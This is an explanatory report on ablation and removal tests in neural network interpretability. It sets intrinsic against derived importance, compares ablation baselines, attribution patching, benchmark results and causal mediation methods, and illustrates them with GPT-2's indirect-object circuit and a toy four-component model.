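# Removal tests and the difference between intrinsic and derived importance

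## What it means for a component to matter in itself

A removal test checks whether one part of a system matters. The tester replaces the part with a stand-in and measures how the outcome changes. The result shows how much the outcome depends on the part, but not whether the part matters in itself or only because something else works through it.

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, illustrate the difference between intrinsic and derived importance with three trains. Train A runs late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. Suppose each leaves twenty minutes late. If B had left on time, C would have too, so B's delay matters a great deal by the removal test. But B added nothing to the delay, since all twenty minutes came from A.

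Here, a component is any unit of a system that someone can intervene on separately. Intrinsic importance is the importance a component has through what it contributes itself. Derived importance is the importance it has only because other components act through it or depend on it. B's importance looks derived, but "what it contributes itself" can be read in several ways, and the train example is enough to distinguish them.

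### Four questions

One can ask whether the component adds anything to what it received. A added twenty minutes and B added none. Janzing and colleagues give a second case, in which three authors write a document in turn, each adding one section and passing the whole on. But the last author could have changed all three sections, the middle author two and the first author only one, so a reader who finds a mistake in the opening section may also blame the middle author for leaving it there. Janzing and colleagues accept both measures, what an author added and what an author could have changed, and treat them as different quantities.

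One can also ask whether the component acts on the outcome directly. B acts on C with nothing in between, while A reaches C only through B. By this criterion, B matters in itself and A does not, even though A adds all of the delay and B adds none. The answer depends on how finely one describes the system. If the description includes the platform staff who hold C back, B no longer acts on C directly either.

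One can also ask whether the component matters regardless of what else is present. Suppose C also waits for a fourth train, D, and D is twenty minutes late as well. Now B's delay makes no difference to C, although nothing about B has changed. If D runs on time, B's delay again delays C by the full twenty minutes.

The remaining question about goals is whether an agent wants something for its own sake. One dispatcher may work hard to get B in on time out of concern for B's passengers, and another only to protect the connection with C, yet the two may behave alike all day. Moral philosophers have long studied this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it by repeatedly asking why something is good. It is good to help people in need because it is good that their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it brings them pleasure.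 If things get their goodness from other things in this way, the chain has to end in something that is good in itself.

In 1903, the British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by asking whether it would be good if it existed entirely alone. This is roughly the reverse of a removal test, because it keeps one thing and takes away everything else instead of taking one part out of a system. The two tests can give different results for money. Removing money from a person's life may do great harm, but a pile of banknotes in an empty universe would be worth nothing.

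In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argues that "wanted for its own sake" does not mean the same as "important in itself". She distinguishes ends from means, and separately distinguishes things that have value in themselves from things that get their value from another source. A thing can be an end and still owe its value to something outside it. The encyclopedia's example, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. People may treasure the pen for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. The question about goals therefore needs separate treatment, since answering any of the other three does not settle it.

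### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

Comparing answers to these questions requires an exact description of who depends on whom. The usual tool is a structural model, a set of equations with one equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, which, with shorter names for the variables, comes to this:

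- Gas = Supply × Knob
- Flame = Gas × Igniter
- Meat = Flame × Placed

Supply, Igniter and Placed are 1 if the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The other variables range from 0 to 3, where Meat = 0 means raw and Meat = 3 means well done. With the knob at 3 and Supply, Igniter and Placed at 1, Gas, Flame and Meat all equal 3. In each equation, the variable on the left depends on those on the right, not the other way round.

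An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. For example, setting the flame to low means replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. Meat then falls to 1, which means rare. Gas stays at 3 because a change affects only the variables downstream of it. Interventions also give meaning to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true because the altered equations give Meat = 1.

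An intervention can set a variable to the value it already has, which keeps the variable from responding to other changes. If we hold Flame at its actual value of 3 and then turn Gas down to 2, Meat stays at 3. Without the hold, Flame would have fallen with Gas, and Meat would have been 2. Holding a component at its value from the unaltered run while changing something else is called freezing, and it is the standard way to block one route of influence and leave the others open.

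*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the same ideas in general form. A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. The basic kind of intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. A removal test is an intervention of this kind, and the constant is the baseline: zero, an average, or the value the component has on another input.

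Artificial neural networks suit this treatment unusually well. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a network as a complete causal graph that fully accounts for how any input becomes an output. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with brains, economies or the weather. In that sense researchers already know all of a network's low-level causal facts, but they lack an account of those facts that a person can follow.

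Such an account has to start by choosing a unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, including single neurons, attention heads (described below), whole layers, and directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. The model's architecture already defines neurons and heads, but finding a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron usually takes an additional step, such as training a second network. This report calls all of these units components.

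### How the parts of a transformer share one channel

The most important networks for the later sections are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of a residual stream. At each token's position, the stream is the running sum of the token's initial numbers and everything the layers so far have added. Components read from the stream, which does no processing itself, and add the results of their computations back to it.

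Each layer contains two kinds of component. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a block of ordinary artificial neurons) works on each position separately. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At the receiving position, the head forms a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and from each earlier one. How well they match determines how strongly the head "attends" to each position. A separate set of weights determines what information the head moves. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, where a higher score means a higher probability.

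Each component adds its output to the stream, where it remains available to every later component and to the final conversion into logits. A head can therefore affect the output directly, by changing what later heads do, or both. Later components can also cancel what it writes, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to clear space in the stream, by reading what others wrote and adding its negative.

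A removal test inside a network is called an ablation. Researchers often use ablations to look for a circuit, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines as a subgraph of the model's computation responsible for some behaviour. In practice, a circuit is a subset of the components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, and it can be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit by replacing the attention heads outside it with averages. The circuit almost always made the same choice as the full model on prompts that the full model answers correctly, but it reproduced only about 15% of the model's mistakes.

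A circuit can also contain components that matter to its task only because they matter to tasks in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits made of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task, because the circuits shared most of their components.

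Mueller raises a related difficulty about which components to include in a circuit. Some components have no measurable effect on the output themselves but influence others that do. Including all of them makes the circuit too large to read, but leaving them out hides why the later components behave as they do. Mueller advises choosing according to the circuit's purpose. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need only the components that affect the output, but predicting how the model will behave on new inputs requires at least some of the rest.

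### Indirect object identification

This report will often refer to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Researchers usually score the model by the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

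Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to seven classes. In the example sentence they work as follows.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Copy information about the token before, "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads left at "went" |
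| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | Pick up the signal and steer the name mover heads away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover heads | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | Normally do not move the name to the output, but do so when researchers ablate the name mover heads |

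Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help by making the model's wrong answers less confident. The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which a network's output partly recovers after an ablation.

It is hard to say whether several of these heads matter in themselves. The name mover heads copy a name already in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend. The backup heads have a function that other heads already perform on an ordinary run.

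### A four-component example

Real heads do several things at once, which makes it hard to see why two measures of importance disagree about them. A much smaller system keeps only the awkward features. It has two inputs, x and c, four components and one output, Y. We consider the case where both inputs are 1.

| | Equation | Role | Value when x = c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A = x | Source: brings in the signal | 1 |
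| R | R = A | Relay: passes on the signal and adds nothing | 1 |
| B | B = A·(1−R) | Backup: carries the signal only if R does not | 0 |
| C | C = c | Independent writer: owes nothing to the others | 1 |
| Y | Y = 3·max(R, B) + C | Output | 4 |

The factor (1−R) keeps the backup, B, at 0 while R is 1. If A is 1 and R is 0, then B is 1. The maximum in the last line ensures that the signal counts only once, even if someone forces R and B to carry it together. The 3 gives the signal three times the weight of C's contribution. All four components take only the values 0 and 1, so 0 is the natural baseline for removing one.

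R, B and A only loosely resemble parts of the IOI circuit. B backs up R roughly as the backup name mover heads back up the name mover heads, and A, like the duplicate token heads, affects the output only through other components. But unlike R, a name mover head also selects which name to copy.

Whether an effect counts as direct again depends on how the system is described. If a model of the same system included only A, C and Y, its equation for the output would be Y = 3·A + C, and A would act on Y directly.

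The relay and the backup have the same structure as a well-known puzzle about causation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy will throw only if she does not, and the window breaks if either of them throws. Suzy's throw corresponds to the relay and Billy's to the backup. When A is 1, the backup's equation reduces to B = 1−R, and the two cases have the same equations. In either case, two people can know every equation and value and still disagree about which components matter.

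## View one: a component matters as much as its removal changes the output

On the simplest view, a component's importance is how much the outcome changes when you remove it. A component can therefore matter even if, like train B, it adds nothing of its own.

The view has a good deal in its favour, because a removal test changes one component and leaves the prompt and the model's weights alone, so any change in the output must come from the intervention. Many other methods only observe the network. Some researchers, for instance, took a head's attention weights as a sign of what the network relied on, but Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that the weights often do not correlate with importance, as Huang notes in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026). Even Mueller, who criticises removal tests at length, accepts that they give more faithful evidence than correlations.

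Removal tests also take little compute on small models, since they need one extra run per component per prompt. Huang's whole experiment on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor. In 2019 Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an early Google language model, and found that most contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

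The strongest argument is the practical one that setting a head's output to zero directly measures the effect of pruning it, since pruning sets that output to zero permanently. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, zeroes heads for this reason, to find out what happens when a group of them is completely off. The effects can be large and selective. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five chosen heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, while zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%.

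Other uses are harder to predict. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and applying circuits, reports that a circuit's ablation results may not match how well it works in applications.

### From prompt to score

A removal test on the sentence about Mary and John has four steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the network on the prompt and record the metric.
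3. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace one component's output with a baseline value. Everything downstream recomputes from the new value.
4. Subtract the new metric from the old one, and average the difference over many prompts.

Because later components are free to respond, the result is the component's total effect.

Both the metric and the replacement can make a removal test misleading. GPT-2 small gets 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so its accuracy cannot fall when a head is removed. It gets 99.5% right on a simple copying task, but there removing a head may make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both cases.

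Huang also found a bug in an existing implementation. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads through one matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The faulty code zeroed a slice of the numbers after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. Its scores barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

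With the error fixed, the scores were consistent on new prompts. Huang ranked the heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. But it was unclear whether these heads mattered specifically for copying. They also affected the addition task, and in a larger rerun their specificity to copying was no greater than chance could explain.

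### The baseline is part of the question

A network cannot run with a gap in it, so every removal needs a baseline. There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random.
- Activation patching between paired prompts uses its output on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. Some researchers call this counterfactual ablation and use "activation patching" for all four.

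Mueller illustrates the paired version with subject-verb agreement. "The manager" takes "is", and "The managers" takes "are". The researcher records a neuron's value on the plural prompt, inserts it while the model runs on the singular prompt, and measures how much more likely "are" becomes relative to "is".

The pair of prompts determines what the test measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name. A component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not produce any name without it.

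Researchers can also reverse the patch, starting from the altered prompt and restoring one component to its original value. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) treat the original patch as a test of whether a component is necessary and the reversed patch as a test of whether it is sufficient.

A poor baseline can also do damage of its own. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts false information. The new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components carry, so that later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training. A removal score adds the two effects together, although only deletion reflects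 what the component was contributing.

Zero is the most obviously questionable replacement value, since a component may never output zero on a real prompt. Mueller considers it unprincipled unless zero is the component's normal resting value. Values from real runs are safer, but combining them can still produce an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for simple cases. For example, if every natural activation lies inside a circle, combining the horizontal coordinate of one with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point outside the circle.

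How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two on the units most involved in grammatical judgements. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more, because the units' average outputs were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero. The GPT-2 result matters because much of the research on circuits uses that model.

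A gentler baseline, such as mean ablation, is not always more informative. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation hardly separated the heads linked to reasoning from a comparison group, because ablating either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to remove the effect of spoofing by choosing the least harmful baseline. They replace component A's output with the constant

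a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ].

Here X is a prompt from the task, M(X) is the model's normal prediction, and M_A(X, a) is its prediction when A's output is fixed at a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages over prompts. A's importance is the loss that remains at a*. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

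A baseline chosen independently of the prompt removes all the information the component carried about it. Two such baselines lose the same information, so if one does more harm than the other, the extra harm must come from spoofing. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use such baselines, and none of them can give a lower loss than a*. This holds for random baselines too, because their loss is an average of the losses of various constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The argument does not cover patching between paired prompts, because the inserted value depends on the prompt and may carry some of the information.

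Li and Janson measured the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of what the older methods measured was disruption. Scores from optimal ablation also had the highest rank correlation with scores from paired prompts, at 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

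The baseline also affects how whole circuits compare. With the older baselines, automatic search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-built IOI circuit and had 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing by the removed components had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was.

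Optimal ablation also has limits. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value may convey information to later components. The formula also doesn't require a* to be a value that the component ever takes. Finally, the method equates removal with the loss of information about the prompt, so a component with the same output on every prompt scores zero, no matter how much the model depends on that output.

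Later, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) listed it as one of several ways to limit the distortion that interventions cause, and *Thinking Sparks!* left it for future work. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested a reduced version, and their results appear below.

### Estimating many removals at once

One run per component becomes expensive in a large model with many thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component's output is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the estimated change in the metric m is

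∇m · (a′ − a),

where ∇m is the gradient, which gives the rate at which m responds to small changes in a. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every component. The method also works on edges, the connections along which one component reads another's output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) puts the cost of ranking every edge at two forward passes and one backward pass.

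The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from a to a′. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to curvature introduced by the rest of the network. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature therefore made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead compute the curvature of the whole network in the direction of the patch. Doing this in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

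Integrated gradients, an older way to reduce the error in attribution patching, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. A newer method measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. This works because errors on a single prompt tend to be in the same direction. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that the method cut the error by up to 26% on single prompts. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut it by 75–79%.

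The choice of estimate can change the circuit. Li and Subramani ran integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, relevance patching, on the same tasks. On average, 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit appeared in both. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

### Which methods find the best circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares such methods on the same models and tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

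Each method ranks the edges or components. The benchmark keeps the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and replaces everything else with values from a paired prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that returns:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)).

Two scores summarize f across circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. CMD therefore penalizes a circuit that outperforms the full model.

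The table compares the methods using selected CMD scores from *MIB* (2025). Unless marked otherwise, the methods used paired prompts to score edges. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC Easy, Gemma | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
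| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, mean baseline | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, optimal baseline | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients did best on average across both scores. Optimal ablation scored about the same as mean ablation, and both did worse than paired prompts. This is only weak evidence against optimal ablation, because the benchmark judges circuits using paired prompts, which favours methods that also use them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also could only learn the baselines beforehand, whereas Li and Janson prefer to learn the baselines and the circuit together.

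Exact patching did much worse than attribution patching on Qwen, which is surprising because attribution patching only estimates what exact patching measures. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so it ran on fewer examples. Another possible reason is that the benchmark removes many edges together, and their separate effects may not predict their joint effect. This problem affects every method that scores one removal at a time.

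Entrants have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. Averaging the rankings of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients and 2.30 for exact patching.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, then took first place on the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking of components by leaving a different number of them intact at each training step, rather than removing them one at a time. Arora and colleagues also point out that CPR has no upper limit, so a circuit can score higher by exaggerating the model's preference for the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute most of the method's lead to this exaggeration. They compared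 the published Matryoshka circuits with circuits from their own method, which also learns from removing sets of components. On a scale derived from CMD, with a maximum of 12, their circuits scored 9.1 and the Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0.

Single removals did well in the same study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of three models on five tasks and evaluated the results with scores that have a maximum of 1 and favour small circuits. Exact patching of one head at a time averaged 0.64 for the damage caused by removing the circuit and 0.59 for faithfulness. Their own method, with one fixed setting per model, averaged 0.65 and 0.59. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, exact patching took up to 97 minutes per task, while their method took at most 16.

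### Removing each part of the four-component example

In the example with a source A, a relay R, a backup B and an independent writer C, the output Y is 4 when both inputs are 1. Setting A to 0 stops the signal, and Y falls to 1. Setting C to 0 lowers Y to 3. Setting B to 0 leaves Y at 4, because B is already 0. Setting R to 0 also leaves Y at 4, because B then becomes 1 and carries the signal instead. The removal scores are therefore 3 for A, 0 for R, 0 for B and 1 for C.

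Other versions of the test give different scores. The averages below are for inputs that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the gradient column is calculated as if the components could also take values in between.

| | Set to 0 | Set to its average | Gradient estimate of setting it to 0 | Restored in a run where both inputs are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
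| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

R's average is 0.5, a value it never takes on a real run. Setting R to 0.5 passes on half the signal but also holds the backup to half strength, so Y drops by 1.5, which is an example of spoofing. The optimal baseline for R is 0, which does no harm on any input, so optimal ablation gives R zero importance, as zero ablation does. The gradient gives R the full 3 because weakening R slightly does not bring in enough of the backup to replace it, but 3 is the wrong estimate of what removing R does. Restoring R also gives it a score of 3, since the backup has no signal to carry in that run.

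Removal to zero correctly predicts that deleting R alone would not change Y. But R and B both score 0, even though R carried the whole signal on the actual run and B carried none. The individual scores also don't show that Y would fall by 3 if R and B were both missing, or that A, which scores 3, acts only through other components.

The problem also arises in real networks. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used patching to score the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the name mover heads scored 0.14 and their backup heads scored 0.74. The name movers scored higher than the backups only when the researchers also froze downstream components.

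## View two: separate a component's direct effect from its effect through others

The IOI name mover heads outscored their backups only when researchers froze the components downstream, because a frozen backup cannot take over. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, uses this kind of freezing to divide one variable's effect on another into a direct part and a part that runs through intermediate variables, called mediators. On the most literal reading of "matters in itself", a component's intrinsic importance is its direct effect, and its derived importance is its effect through mediators.

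Pearl (2013, first published in 2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely, so its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it would otherwise be to become pregnant. Its direct effect is a biological relationship that stays the same across populations. Direct effects also matter in discrimination law. Pearl quotes a US court ruling in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

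### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose X changes from x* to x, and Z stands for the mediators between X and the outcome Y. Let Z(x) be the value the mediators take when X is x, and Y(x, z) the outcome when X is x and the mediators are held at z. Then:

- Total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- Natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))
- Natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

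The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when X changes but the mediators keep their original values. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when X stays the same but the mediators take the values they would have had if X had changed. In a population, researchers average each effect over individuals.

Robins and Greenland defined this direct effect in 1992 and called it "pure". Pearl adopted the definition but renamed the effect "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). For a controlled direct effect, the researcher instead chooses the level at which to hold the mediators.

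Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. To add some numbers, suppose the drug alone improves a patient's condition by 2 points, aspirin alone improves it by 3, and the two together improve it by 9. The patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, so the drug's total effect is 9. The natural direct effect is 2, the benefit of the drug without the aspirin. The natural indirect effect is 3, the benefit of the aspirin without the drug. These add up to 5, and the other 4 points come from the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

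Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, taking the drug away while the patient keeps taking aspirin lowers the score from 9 to 3, so the direct effect of the reverse change is −6. The total effect is therefore 3 − (−6) = 9. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total.

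Without linearity, someone has to decide whether to count the interaction as part of the direct or the indirect effect. Robins and Greenland also defined a "total indirect effect", which is the total effect minus the pure direct effect. This assigns the extra 4 points to the aspirin route and gives it a score of 7 instead of 3, though the equations provide no reason to prefer either score.

### From patients to language models

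Natural effects are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But researchers can run the same sentence through a neural network under any intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2 models, with the text as the cause and neurons or attention heads as the mediators.

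In their worked example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and they measure the model's probability of "he" divided by its probability of "she". This ratio is about 0.14, and it rises to 13.1 when "man" replaces "nurse". They find the direct effect relative to one neuron by changing the word but holding the neuron at its "nurse" value, and the indirect effect by keeping the word but setting the neuron to its "man" value.

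On a set of sentences that differed only in "she" or "he", changing ten attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144. The direct and indirect effects of the top heads also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is far from linear. But on the sentences about professions, the individual indirect effects of GPT-2 small's neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

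This use of mediation analysis produced confusing terminology. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues define a component's indirect effect as the metric on a normal run minus the metric after setting the component to another value, which is the score from an ordinary removal test. It is "indirect" because it describes the input's effect through the component, but it is the total effect of the component itself. *HydraHead* (2026), a study of attention heads, says that activation patching measures a direct effect, although later components can respond in the usual procedure.

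Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the interaction term also affects activation patching. Let a be the original prompt, a′ the altered one and M the component. The removal score is then the score from restoring M in the altered run, plus

Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

This last quantity is the interaction between M and everything that bypasses it. Restoring head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), an IOI name mover, scored 2.575, while removing it scored only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. The relay R in the four-component example shows the same pattern more clearly, scoring 3 when restored and 0 when removed.

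The interaction disappears if the output depends linearly on what the component and its bypass write, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the two scoring methods ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On IOI prompts with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. This explains why the effects nearly added up for Vig and colleagues, whose prompts for attention heads differed by a single pronoun.

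### Path patching

Vig and colleagues measured what passes through a component by any route. To find the heads that affect the output without going through other heads, Wang and colleagues invented path patching. They paired each IOI prompt with an altered prompt that has the same wording but three unrelated names. Measuring the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver takes four steps:

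1. Run the model on both prompts and record all the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again. Give the sender its value from the altered prompt and freeze every other head at its value from the original prompt. Let the MLP layers and the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream, recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have in this run. The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, or the query, key or value input of later heads.
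4. Run the original prompt one last time with the receiver set to the recorded value and no heads frozen. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered run.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. On the IOI task, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way caused a large drop in the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, and they called these heads negative name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards. The last step always measures the output. This matters because, as Mueller points out, one component can affect a second and the second a third without the first affecting the third.

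Some later versions do not freeze the components between sender and receiver. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lets them respond, so its scores include every route from one head to the other. A high score therefore does not establish that the sender affects the receiver directly.

The choice of what to freeze can also change the result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares interventions that swap a model's whole internal state at some point with interventions along a learned direction. With the attention weights frozen, swapping the whole state kept 90% of its effect. For the learned interventions, the effect outside the intended route went mostly through the attention weights.

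Path patching can also cause spoofing, because it mixes values from two runs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies path patching to a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Restoring one early head alone recovered most of the useful signal, but restoring any one of four other heads alone made classification worse. The paper's explanation is that these heads' outputs only make sense alongside the early head's signal. If so, their negative direct effects come partly from the test and do not mean that the heads harm classification in normal operation.

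### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is a cheaper way to estimate direct effects. The model turns the final residual stream into logits with an unembedding matrix, which contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can apply this matrix to a single component's output h and skip all the layers in between. On the IOI task, the component's contribution to the logit difference is

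h · (u_Mary − u_John),

where u_Mary and u_John are the directions for the two names. This takes one ordinary run and no interventions.

Apart from the final layer norm, the result is the same as setting the component to zero and freezing everything else, including the MLP layers. The layer norm makes the scale inexact, but Wang and colleagues found that attempts to correct for this were complicated and gave similar results. They used the method to check that name movers copy names. The more these heads attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

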